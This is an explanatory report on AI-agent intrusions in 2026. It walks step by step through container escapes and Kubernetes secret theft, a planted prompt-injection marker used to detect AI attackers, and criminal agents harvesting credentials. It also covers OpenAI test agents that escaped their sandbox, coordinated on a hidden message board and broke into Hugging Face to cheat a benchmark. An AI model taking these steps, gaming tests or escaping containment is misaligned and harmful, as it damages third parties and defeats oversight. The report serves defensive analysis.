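The agent in this case moved from the notebook towards the surrounding container cluster. It first checked many possible ways out of its container in one sweep. It could not escape through a known flaw in the operating system, but the container had access to the control channel of Docker, the software that runs containers. Anyone who controls Docker can start a new container with full rights over the host, and the agent did this to read the host's password file and a private login key.

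The notebook also held a service-account token for the Kubernetes cluster. The account had permission to read stored secrets, so the agent obtained database passwords, Amazon keys and an OpenAI key. Clark describes these as the cluster's entire secret store, but the published script reads only one section of the cluster. Removing the account's permission to read secrets would have blocked this route, but the agent would still have controlled the host.

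The agent tested its delivery method with harmless text before sending its real scripts. Clark considers this typical of an autonomous harness, but careful programmers also test their tools this way.

### A person who was faster than the agent

The May intruder took 67 minutes to get from a marimo notebook through the secrets store to a gateway. In September 2026, Sysdig described a person who took the same route in eight seconds, according to The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026).

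Preparation took much longer. The person spent about four hours building and debugging the tools and stored eight scripts on the notebook so that one command could run the whole chain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE*. A rehearsed script can be faster than an agent because no model has to read the results between steps.

Sysdig had also planted a file containing an instruction for any language model that read it to print a hidden marker. Every AI-driven attacker that Sysdig had profiled on this flaw printed the marker, but this person inspected the file twice and never did. Sysdig called that its clearest sign yet of an attacker working without a language model. The marker's record is weaker evidence if Sysdig used the marker to decide which attackers were AI-driven.

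Some agents would also ignore the file. In June, Sysdig captured the instructions of an attack tool running on somebody else's unprotected model server. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) quotes several that tell the model to treat text from a target as data and never follow instructions in it. A missing marker therefore doesn't prove that a person is in control. In the September case, the long session and the hand-built scripts are better evidence of human control.

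### Direct evidence from captured instructions

Investigators can learn things from an agent's captured instructions that its commands leave unclear. The June tool gave its model a goal and let the model choose web requests until it could run commands on the target. Sysdig saw the tool attack only private practice systems, so the tool was still in development. By contrast, Clark writes that in the May intrusion Sysdig had observed the agent's "actions but never its brain".

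Symantec obtained similar evidence in the summer of 2026 with a decoy AI service. The decoy captured instructions for an agent with about 74 tools that could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. The decoy did not run the tools, so the instructions show how the agent was meant to work but not how well it worked. Such records can also contain signs of human control, such as the repeated orders to retry reported in Zenity Labs' *bring your own agent hijacking exposed ai backends to power offensive operations*.

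In JADEPUFFER, an extortion attack that Sysdig recorded in late June, the best evidence of an agent was its recovery from a failed login. The agent tested two explanations for the failure and had a working fix 31 seconds later, according to Express Computer's *Meet JADEPUFFER*. The attack code also contained plain-English explanations of its steps, but a model could have written that code in advance. A person had still chosen the victim and set up the servers, Clark told CyberScoop in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*.

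### Was the network a decoy?

The network in the 10 May intrusion was probably a decoy, although Clark's account does not rule out a customer's system. In April, Sysdig had set up marimo servers with realistic fake credentials to attract attackers. The reports of the 29 May and September cases also describe planted traps. If every AI-driven attacker exploiting this flaw printed the hidden marker, the 10 May network must have contained a trap too.

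Sysdig's use of the word "victim" doesn't establish that a target was a real system rather than a decoy. Sysdig wrote of a "victim environment" in the 29 May case, even though that server contained traps. *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* (Morin, 2026) seems to use the same word for the April decoy. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1670* lists Amazon's cloud customers among those harmed, but it relies on Sysdig's account and two news reports.

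If the network was a decoy, the intruder stole no real company's data. Sysdig would also have set up the route to the database, so the case, like Unit 42's experiment with Zealot, would be little evidence of how often agents succeed against real companies. But the attacker was real and presumably believed the network was too, so the attacker's choices of commands are still useful evidence. A decoy also lets investigators record every stage of an attack, which is difficult on a company's ordinary systems.

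### Who made the decisions on 10 May

Sysdig attributes only the later part of the intrusion to an agent, and someone else may have carried out the earlier part. The notebook session came from an address in Indonesia, and the stolen keys reappeared through Cloudflare after a 48-minute gap. Clark suggests that the attacker was moving the keys between two sets of tools, but puts the gap at four minutes, which does not match the timestamps. A person could have collected the keys and passed them to an agent, or one criminal could have sold them to another. Morin writes that an AI-driven attacker "doesn't pause", which, if correct, suggests that the gap was due to a person.

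It is unknown whether a person chose the notebook as a target or a scanner found it while searching the internet for exposed servers. The agent itself seems to have chosen the database, after finding the database's password on the gateway.

The agent probably chose most of its steps on the gateway as well, but the harness may have told it what to look for. Clark argues that agents adapt when something goes wrong, but describes no failure that this one overcame. The agent of 29 May gives a little more evidence of adaptation, because it had a second way into the host if its first method was unavailable.

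It is also unclear what ended the run. The agent may have considered its task complete after copying the six tables, its operator may have stopped it, or it may have reached a limit in the harness.

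## Credential theft at scale with criminal AI agents

In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker used AI agents to steal thousands of third-party credentials in less than six hours. Mandiant investigated the case and suspects a financial motive. The attacker ran the operation from one organisation's cloud account, which they had already broken into, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), which summarises Google's September threat report. By contrast, the intruder Sysdig recorded in May followed one route to a single database.

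### The six-hour harvest

The operator used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a collection of written instructions to build a system of several agents. The instructions included playbooks prepared in advance for different parts of the campaign, as Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* explains. The agents then scanned for vulnerable systems, collected credentials, fixed technical problems and switched between internet addresses, all without needing human intervention.

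Working from the victim's cloud account also helped disguise the attack. The requests came from a legitimate business's addresses, so the organisations receiving them had less reason to block them.

The six hours cover planning, building and running the campaign, but probably not the original break-in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* attributes the break-in to the agents, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) places it before the attacker assembled them. It is also unclear how long the playbooks took to write.

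Ordinary software can also steal credentials in bulk, so the number stolen is a poor measure of what the agents contributed. Cybersecurity Dive describes a campaign that compromised at least 766 servers and needed no manual work once it had identified a target. When a conventional scanner crashes or a target starts blocking it, a person has to notice and fix the problem, but here the agents did that themselves and kept the operation running. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers saw no new hacking technique in the campaign and considered its speed and independence the important part.

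An earlier operation, Bissa scanner, relied much less on agents. *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (The DFIR Report, April 2026) described a server whose operator had scanned millions of targets and broken into more than 900. The operator used Claude Code and OpenClaw mainly to understand and debug the attack software. A member of the research team told iTnews that the operator's own scanning program, not Claude, delivered the attacks.

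### Recon and the sorting of stolen keys

An attacker with thousands of stolen credentials has to find out which ones work and what they give access to. Google found an exposed server running a system called Recon that did this. Its folders contained instructions for agents, a file on researching software flaws, a memory folder and a folder named after OpenClaw. Shortly after Google detected the server, the exposed directory became a working dashboard that organised and checked more than 23,800 secrets in real time, including keys to cloud and AI services.

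Google's analysts say that such agents can also find flaws and attack servers, unlike older malware, which waits on an infected computer and copies its passwords. Recon's files fit their description of these agents, but the secrets on its dashboard don't show how the operator obtained them. The operator could have bought some of them or stolen them with ordinary malware.

Agents are better suited to sorting keys than to carrying out a long intrusion, because a mistake with one key doesn't affect the next. An agent that sorts 95% of keys correctly would get about 22,600 of Recon's 23,800 right. If it were equally reliable at each step of a 32-step attack, it would usually fail to finish.

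An agent can also verify each stolen key itself, because the service either accepts or rejects it. But each test leaves a record with the service, so the key's owner has a chance to notice the theft.

A script can test keys in a familiar format, but an agent can also read the text around an unlabeled password in a configuration file and work out which system the password belongs to. It can then judge which keys are worth using first. At two minutes each, a person would need almost 800 hours to review Recon's secrets.

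Criminals have a commercial reason to automate the sorting of stolen login data. Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* reports that the markets for this data are crowded and resale margins are shrinking, which makes hours of manual sorting harder to justify.

A campaign in November 2026 both stole credentials and sorted them. TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* reports that the security company CloudSEK recovered ten days of the attackers' records. The attackers watched public logs of new security certificates to spot newly launched applications, then tested them for a known flaw. They used AI to find targets, check the stolen keys and rank them by their likely black-market value. Bissa scanner had exploited the same flaw, and patches for it had been available since December 2025.

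### The DeepSeek session of 7 May

Unit 42 recovered the log of an agent session in which an attack went badly. In the session, on 7 May 2026, a Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek in a harness called Hermes Agent. The attacker sent the agent commands through the messaging app Telegram and had given it a tool for searching FOFA, a database of systems exposed to the internet.

The agent began with a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a public attack program, found 84 Langflow servers and scanned them. One appeared vulnerable, but the attack works only if the server logs visitors in automatically or has a public workflow, and this one met neither condition. The agent noted that it was "stuck" and that probably none of the 84 servers was exploitable. It decided to look for a flaw that affected more systems.

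It then counted the exposed servers of ten product families and searched GitHub for popular attack programs published that year. It chose n8n, which automates routine work between applications. FOFA listed 647,017 n8n servers worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. The n8n flaw had the maximum severity score, and 258 GitHub users had starred the attack program, which the agent took as a sign that attackers were using it widely.

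This change of plan was sensible, but the reasoning behind it was poor. Stars measure interest in a program, and many of the people who gave them may have been defenders. More importantly, the agent at first overlooked that the n8n attack also has a requirement, a web form that accepts files from visitors who haven't logged in.

The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese servers and checked the software version on roughly 40. Three ran vulnerable versions. One of these had three forms, but all of them required a login. The agent reread the attack program only after discovering this, and recognised that the attack needed a form that was open without a login. It scanned more than 50 other servers without finding one before the log ended.

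The agent did not compromise any targets. The attacker's confirmed successes came from separate manual work, in which they took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix networking equipment and ran commands on 11 marimo notebook servers. Between the agent and the manual work, the attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets.

The agent searched, made choices and changed direction by itself, but it never got into a system, so Unit 42 overstates the result when it calls the session proof of a "functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". Unit 42's claim that the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting analysis in minutes also seems exaggerated, because the agent ran only a few database searches and version checks on about 40 servers.

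The team's claim that the agent failed narrowly is better supported. Ordinary login settings stopped it, and it had tried only a small part of the available targets. If 1% of the Chinese n8n servers (about 250) had been exploitable, a random sample of 100 would still have missed them all about 37% of the time. An agent with a larger budget could have kept trying more servers.

The agent harmed the attacker more than it harmed the victims. When the attacker asked it to start a file server, it shared the whole home directory instead of a separate folder. This exposed the attacker's keys, target lists and session logs to the internet, which allowed Unit 42 to read them.

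### Who pays for the attempts

Failures like these matter little to a criminal if each attempt is cheap. An attack is worth trying when the chance of success multiplied by the value of what would be stolen exceeds the cost. AISI estimated that a full test run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. If an attack on a real company cost the same and one in a thousand succeeded, each success would cost $1,190 on average. A human intruder with the same success rate who spent an hour on each target would need about a thousand hours per success.

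Google's September report lists the price of premium models and computing power as one of the main barriers for criminals. Many avoid paying by stealing access. Rubín's *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* describes how malware now collects the access tokens and settings that AI tools store on users' computers. The average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026, according to Biometric Update.

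The research non-profit METR was one of the victims. An attacker found an exposed control page for an agent, prompted the agent to reveal its access key for a model provider, and used the key for about three weeks. METR valued the credits the attacker used at about $600,000, or almost $29,000 a day.

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Mandiant saw faster losses in some of its 2026 cases. Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases they reached $1 million before anyone stopped them. One day's charges of $100,000 would pay for nearly 1,200 of AISI's largest runs with Claude Opus 4.6, at about $85 each.

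Thieves also resell the access through underground shops, at $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. A run of 100 million tokens would cost between $10 and $2,500. Buyers at the upper end may be paying for anonymity or for a model manipulated into ignoring its safeguards, since the price is clearly not a bargain.

Attackers can use stolen accounts to expand a campaign at the account owners' expense. The November thieves took 2,989 AI credentials and 7,777 cloud credentials, and used some of them to run their AI tools and rent more scanning servers. Attackers can do this only until the owners notice the bill or the provider revokes the keys. In one of Mandiant's cases, a network of hijacked machines used leaked credentials to make millions of requests to AI models, but lost access after about 24 hours.

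When an attacker uses a model through a stolen account, the model's developer can still read the requests. The attacker in the DeepSeek session had tried Western models through an intermediary service. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had disabled an account probably linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks the attacker turned to DeepSeek because of such controls.

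Attackers can avoid monitoring by AI companies if they run open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by several months, on computers they control. Google suspects that UNC6508, a China-linked group, ran such models inside victims' cloud accounts, according to SiliconANGLE. The victim also pays for the computing in such cases. In April, another attacker used an exposed GitHub token to rent powerful graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, at the victim's expense.

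The attacker in the May session didn't take this precaution. The agent used DeepSeek through the company's own online service, so the company could in principle have monitored the requests or blocked the account, even though its models are open-weight.

### Google's changing judgement on full autonomy

In September, Google said that it had not seen attackers use "fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild". This seems to conflict with its own account of the six-hour harvest, in which the agents needed no manual help. CyberInsider reports a narrower statement, that Google had not seen a system that discovers zero-days and exploits them from end to end. This version removes most of the conflict.

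The same report described a China-linked espionage group that tried to build a more autonomous system. The group used Gemini, Google's model, to design a harness that would observe a target, reason about what to do and carry out tasks in unpredictable environments. It got no further than trying to build the harness, and Google disabled the assets involved. Google could see this attempt because the group was using its model, but the group could have continued with a different one.

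By 16 November, Google had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". The evidence was an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent, which connected to several AI models. When the maker of a popular web application announced a security patch, the system compared the code before and after the patch, looked for the flaw it fixed, then wrote an attack program and ran it. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

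This is a large step beyond September, but a patch reveals where the flaw is. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that, according to Google, models do especially well on patched flaws because they can concentrate on a limited set of sources, while zero-days require a broader search. A comment in the settings file also described the system as a pilot. The server held data stolen from victims, but exploit_agent may not have taken all of it, because the server also held conventional scripts for guessing passwords and installing backdoors.

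Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Such attacks may already have happened, depending on how they are defined. Four days before Google's report, Unit 42 published an analysis of attackers who used Cairn, a freely available harness, to break into semiconductor, defence and civic organisations autonomously. Google adds that current attack harnesses sacrifice stealth for speed and leave recognisable traces, which gives defenders a better chance of catching them.

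### Who made the decisions

| Question | Six-hour harvest | DeepSeek session | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets? | Probably the operator in general terms, with scans finding the individual systems | The agent chose n8n and the individual servers | The operator apparently chose French websites |
| Who chose the steps? | The operator's playbooks set the outline, and the agents filled it in | Mostly the agent, with search and attack tools from the operator | The system's design set the order, and the models found the flaws and wrote the attacks |
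| Who dealt with failures? | The agents | The agent, by changing its target | Unknown |
| Who decided to stop? | Unknown | Unknown, because the log breaks off | Probably the operator, since the system was built to run continuously |

The DeepSeek agent apparently had the most freedom. Unit 42 found no further instructions from the operator after the initial task, and the agent abandoned one product and picked another on its own. Yet it stole nothing, while the agents that followed playbooks took thousands of credentials. For stealing credentials in bulk, a good plan written in advance may be more useful than an agent that can make its own.

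## OpenAI's test models break into Hugging Face: the course of the intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data, credentials and source code. The agents were taking a hacking test on OpenAI's computers, and they attacked Hugging Face because they thought it held material that would help them pass. Unlike in the criminal campaigns, no operator wanted anything stolen.

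### The ExploitGym test

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 problems built from real software flaws, including some in the core of the Linux operating system and in Google's V8 JavaScript engine, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. For each problem, an agent has to write a program that exploits the flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, according to its technical report on the incident, so it ran the test without its misuse classifiers (separate models that block requests or outputs that look like an attack) and without the standing instructions it gives its commercial products.

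Two models took part in the intrusion. OpenAI had trained one of them, a research model it never intended to release, to be persistent and to work with other agents. Most of the activity came from this model. The other was the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the problems were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, despite many attempts. Agents rarely gave up, and they were more likely to try forbidden methods the harder the problem was and the longer they worked on it. The unsolved problems made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that agents discussed with one another.

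The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but from 8 July they reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory, a shared service that supplied them with software packages.

### Why the agents chose Hugging Face

AI researchers often publish benchmarks on Hugging Face, so it was reasonable to guess that the site might have material about ExploitGym. An agent in a training run had made a similar guess in May. It searched Hugging Face for a missing file because it suspected the exercise came from there, and it used a token that one of the site's users had publicly exposed.

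Hugging Face concluded from its logs that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary at length.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a somewhat different motive. The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work. They found that many agents already believed their problems were impossible, so a solution would have been of little use. These agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked, and hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face.

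The investigators had better evidence of motive, because they could read the agents' reasoning while Hugging Face could see only their actions. The two explanations are compatible, since hundreds of agents took part and some downloaded private benchmark files. Under either explanation, the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers", though at least one refused. A LessWrong discussion of the investigation, *brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, quotes an agent that called the activity malicious and declined to participate. A commenter there criticised the terms of the investigation, which let OpenAI remove non-public information from the report. The investigators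 say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

### From a public dataset to private code

| Time (UTC) | What the agents gained | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 08:30 | A base outside OpenAI | A service ran anyone's code without a login |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Tokens of 14 Hugging Face users | Users' credentials were in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Secrets from a production server | A dataset could refer to the server's own files |
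| 11 July, 16:07 | Commands on a production server | A dataset's settings could contain code |
| Late on 11 July | Full control of a host machine | A program's account had too many permissions |
| Around midnight | Administrator-level access to a cluster | The program could read a management tool's credential |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Private source code | The cluster stored a key to the company's network |

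The agents first needed a computer on the internet that they could control. On 9 July, they found a web application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open for anyone to run code in. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the application was linked to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym. The agents gained full control inside the customer's container, but Modal's separation between customers held.

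The next day, an agent called 38148c found the 14 working user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. Meanwhile, other agents were trying to register accounts and requesting access to private datasets. The tokens made this unnecessary, because Hugging Face treated anyone holding a token as the user it belonged to. The tokens allowed the agents to upload files but did not give them access to the company's internal systems.

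Early on 11 July, 38148c used this access to attack the servers that process uploaded datasets. When someone asks to see the first rows of a dataset, one of these servers opens the file. The agent's file referred to another file on the server itself, and three minutes after the upload, the server returned that file's contents as if they were ordinary data. The contents included credentials for Hugging Face's production environment. This weakness, a form of file disclosure, broke the assumption that a dataset can refer only to its own data.

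That afternoon, agents found a template injection flaw that let them run commands as well as read files. The server executed code hidden in text that it was supposed to use only as a template. This text was part of a dataset's settings, which the processing software treated as mere descriptions of data. One agent checked that the attack would work without running a command, and JAN183411 ran one soon afterwards. Agents eventually ran code on 41 of these production servers, which OpenAI calls workers. They also built a control tool that made captured workers check for new commands every five seconds.

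Each worker ran in a container, but an agent that controlled a worker could use the worker's identity to enter a more privileged container and take over the host machine. The permissions were based on the assumption that a program would use them only for its own job. A service account for processing datasets doesn't need permissions that could give it full control of a machine, and tighter ones might have stopped the agent at this point.

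Shortly before midnight, an agent used a worker's service-account token to read the credential of a tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. The tool listed about 54 destinations, which the agent could see but did not all control. It obtained an administrator's view of one cluster, and OpenAI describes this access as read-only. Early on 12 July, agents started a container with full rights over its host in another cluster. The agents had gone from one worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

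Hugging Face protected its source code with both credentials and network restrictions. The restrictions relied on the assumption that any machine on the company's VPN, the private network its staff use, belonged there. The agents had found a VPN key among the secrets stored in a cluster, and late on 12 July they used it to connect their base at Modal to the network. Less than two hours later, they were downloading private code.

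### Controls that held

Some barriers stopped the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol agents ran code on a worker and obtained temporary credentials for its host machine, but the credentials only let them read information about that machine and worker. The cluster denied their requests for wider listings and stored secrets. The outcome depended on which credential an agent held, since another agent got much further with a different identity from the same group of workers.

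According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, which draws on Hugging Face's later timeline, the agents collected credentials for the company's production database, but network restrictions blocked their attempts to connect to it. They did reach an internal database used for processing datasets. Early reports had said that the agents reached the production database.

On 13 July, the agents altered a private code repository and used a proposed change to start its build pipeline, much as hackerbot-claw had done with public projects. The pipeline ran their code, but the change never entered the main code or a release. If it had, the intrusion could have become a supply-chain attack on Hugging Face's users.

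### The 17,613 recovered actions

Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to its replay page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. Some of the evidence came from logs that the agents had left on their base at Modal. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts, which peaked at 7,677 on 11 July, the day the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

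A person typing 40 commands an hour, which CrowdStrike considers the upper limit, would need 440 hours, or 55 eight-hour days, to enter 17,613 commands. The agents averaged about 320 recovered actions an hour on the busiest day, which is not especially fast for AI agents. Vapor Panda's agents peaked at more than 1,500 commands an hour. The true number of actions was probably higher, because the count includes only those that Hugging Face could recover.

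Many attempts failed. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's observation that AI agents increase "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced". When a problem with looking up internet addresses interfered with one attempt, the agent changed its program to use a fixed address. A person could have done the same, but would have needed to notice the problem, find the cause and write the fix before moving on.

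An outside threat-monitoring team catalogued 544 files in two public repositories that the agents had used for storage for less than nine hours, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. The files included dozens of separately named tools and four different systems for controlling captured machines. One well-organised intruder would hardly need four such systems, so the agents were probably duplicating one another's work.

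Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes a much larger collection of more than 80,000 scripts and other pieces of attack material, which its researchers decoded from chains of shortened web links where the agents had hidden them. This figure can't be added to Hugging Face's total, because the agents may have stored the same material many times. Hugging Face told the researchers that it already knew of the material and that the links contained duplicates.

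### How agents reused one another's discoveries

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 found an improvised message board in the shared package service and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk and colleagues. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The board let each agent build on the others' work. When 38148c found the user tokens, it posted them for everyone. The production credentials from the first malicious dataset appeared on the board 26 minutes after the server disclosed them. A second agent then reproduced the dataset attack and shared its version. Hundreds of agents left other projects to try it. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent later repeated the template attack on a different worker.

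Agents that share discoveries can get past a series of barriers that would almost certainly stop a single agent. Suppose each of 700 agents has an independent 0.5% chance of getting past a given barrier. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 97% (1 − 0.995^700). If successful agents share their methods so that all 700 can move on to the next barrier, the group gets past five such barriers about 86% of the time. A single agent working alone would get past all five about once in 320 billion attempts.

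Real agents are less independent than this, since copies of the same model tend to have the same blind spots. But the example shows how agents that individually had little chance of success could make steady progress together. In earlier tests on simulated networks, by contrast, a retry usually had to start from the beginning.

Sharing also drew in new agents. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly took part. Some became coordinators and assigned work to others. Agents agreed on signals for pausing or vetoing an action to avoid interfering with one another, though they still had conflicts.

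Tools and credentials stayed available after the agent that had found them was gone, so the agents' work did not depend on a permanent leader. But activity fell sharply after the main coordinators' runs ended, which suggests that coordination still mattered.

### What the agents reached

The only customer content that Hugging Face says the agents accessed was in five datasets, whose names and files suggest they contained ExploitGym or CyberGym problems and solutions. The agents also read technical records of search queries on the dataset service. OpenAI mentions ten protected rows from an evaluation dataset, and says an agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. These rows may have come from the same five datasets.

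The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They also took credentials for its VPN, code repositories, internal messaging system and accounts with several cloud providers, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. Swarm traces reports that they searched the company's internal Slack messages for information about their test and ignored clear warnings that the data they were taking was sensitive.

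Outside Hugging Face, the agents took over the CyberGym application at Modal. They also used an exposed credential to enter an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They stored stolen credentials and attack files in that account from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents affected the company's own systems or data.

Hugging Face checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. It also found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users run on the site).

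The agents stored some of Hugging Face's keys and other sensitive data in shortened web links that anyone could open, and the links remained public for more than two months. Hugging Face had revoked the keys in July, so they no longer worked when the researchers found them. The other leaked information could still be sensitive, so the researchers removed details of the company's internal systems from the data they published.

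OpenAI writes that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. They did break in and obtain benchmark material, and they did a great deal of damage. But Wijk and colleagues consider the main motive to be understanding the scorer, and they found that the attack produced little that helped with this.

### Do the test conditions make the case unrepresentative?

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by an unusual combination of impossible problems, very persistent models and messages that drew in other agents. Its commercial products also have protections that the test lacked. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym in preliminary experiments with the harness and standing instructions of its coding agent, Codex, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by more than 99%.

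This is a large reduction, but it may not be enough when many agents are running. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have joined. A single agent, 38148c, found both the user tokens and the first weakness in Hugging Face's servers. A smaller attack would probably have been slower and might have failed, but some risk would have remained.

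The scale was also unusual. Few criminals could pay for tens of thousands of agents, some with far more time to reason than OpenAI's products allow. But some criminals use stolen AI accounts, and falling prices will make large groups of agents more affordable.

The missing safeguards make the test more like a criminal attack in one respect, because a criminal who runs an open-weight model can also leave out protective instructions and misuse classifiers. When Hugging Face first investigated, it could not tell whether the intruder was using an open-weight model or a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed. The commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the danger was not limited to an experimental model.

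Hugging Face was a more realistic target than those in most tests. It was a working company with real defences, and unlike in Unit 42's test of Zealot, nobody had planted weaknesses for the agents to find. But Hugging Face processes files from strangers all day, which gave the agents an entry point that many companies do not have. A single success against such a company is weak evidence of how often the same agents would succeed elsewhere.

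Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, sees the incident mainly as a failure of security operations. The agents were trained to exploit software, and OpenAI gave them access to a shared service connected to the internet, which any security engineer should have recognised as dangerous. This explains how the agents got out of OpenAI's test environment, but not how they then got through Hugging Face's separate defences.

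The SANS Internet Storm Center describes that part better. It considers the attacker's speed and autonomy new but the individual techniques familiar. Stolen tokens, excessive permissions and poorly isolated containers all appeared in earlier attacks by people.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers doubt better security alone can prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the case a "major warning shot" in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence. The unusual conditions make this exact incident unlikely to recur, but they offer less reassurance about the behaviour, because training had rewarded agents for cheating and for probing systems outside their tasks, and OpenAI found that both became more common as training went on.

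### A target that nobody named

The agents chose the target. OpenAI's staff selected the test and the models, but nobody named Hugging Face or asked for an attack on any real company. In the criminal and state campaigns, by contrast, people generally chose the victims, or at least the kind of system to attack.

This makes responsibility harder to assign. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case with the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that also began as an experiment and escaped. A reader replied that prosecutors had proved intent in the Morris case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. OpenAI intended to run a dangerous test, but there is no evidence so far that it intended the break-in.

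The agents also chose the steps. Their instructions were to solve ExploitGym problems, and no person gave them a plan for getting into Hugging Face. Many individual agents had less freedom than the group as a whole, because they followed tasks that other agents had assigned.

Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* also emphasises that the agents looked for another way in whenever one failed. They moved from reading files to running commands, and from the internet to the company's VPN when network restrictions protected the code. No one helped them at any point, whereas Zealot's agents had sometimes needed a person to get them out of a loop. With hundreds of agents working in parallel, it mattered less if some got stuck.

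It is less clear who decided when to stop. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended, including those of all the coordinators that the investigators identified. Interest in Hugging Face was also falling because the attack had revealed little about the scorer. Other agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its test with the intrusion until a week later, so nobody there knew to call the agents off.

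## How the Hugging Face intrusion was detected, analysed and stopped

The agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, 11 July 2026, and their last recorded action was on Monday afternoon. Hugging Face's security system detected the intrusion during that time but did not call the staff on duty. OpenAI had received two alerts about the same series of tests before the attack began, but it did not realise until 20 July that its agents were responsible.

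### An alert that did not reach the on-call team

Security software at a large company produces more alerts than people can read. Hugging Face therefore has a language model sort them and looks for signals that belong together, because signals that are harmless alone can be alarming in combination. For example, if an ordinary data-processing job has a 1% chance of setting off each of three independent alarms, all three will go off together about once in a million jobs (0.01^3).

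Hugging Face says that this correlation of signals revealed the intrusion. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), which summarises the company's technical timeline, adds that the system underrated the seriousness of the result and so did not page anyone. Another summary of the timeline, by noze, says that correlation was missing. Hugging Face's own statement supports ZenML's version, but both summaries agree that the severity rating was too low.

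Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, calls this "an escalation bug, not a blind spot". The system already had enough information to recognise an attack, so more sensors would not have fixed the problem.

### What the delay cost

Once the security team got involved, it traced the break-in to the software that reads datasets' settings, shut that software down and cut access to the internal network. According to noze, the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the team had cut network access. The agents were therefore inside for at most about 58 hours. It is unclear when the alert appeared, so the escalation failure may account for most of that time or only part of it. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, the date that Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* mistakenly gives for the containment.

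Judging by the times in OpenAI's technical report, a faster response could have limited the damage. The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server eleven and a half hours after the first leak. If the team had closed the entry point in that time, the agents would have had some stolen credentials but no control of a server. They began downloading private source code almost 33 hours after that first command, so even a response a day after the command could have protected the code.

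The attack also happened on a weekend. Hugging Face now wants serious alerts to page someone within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests the timing contributed to the delay.

### Rebuilding the attack from 17,613 actions

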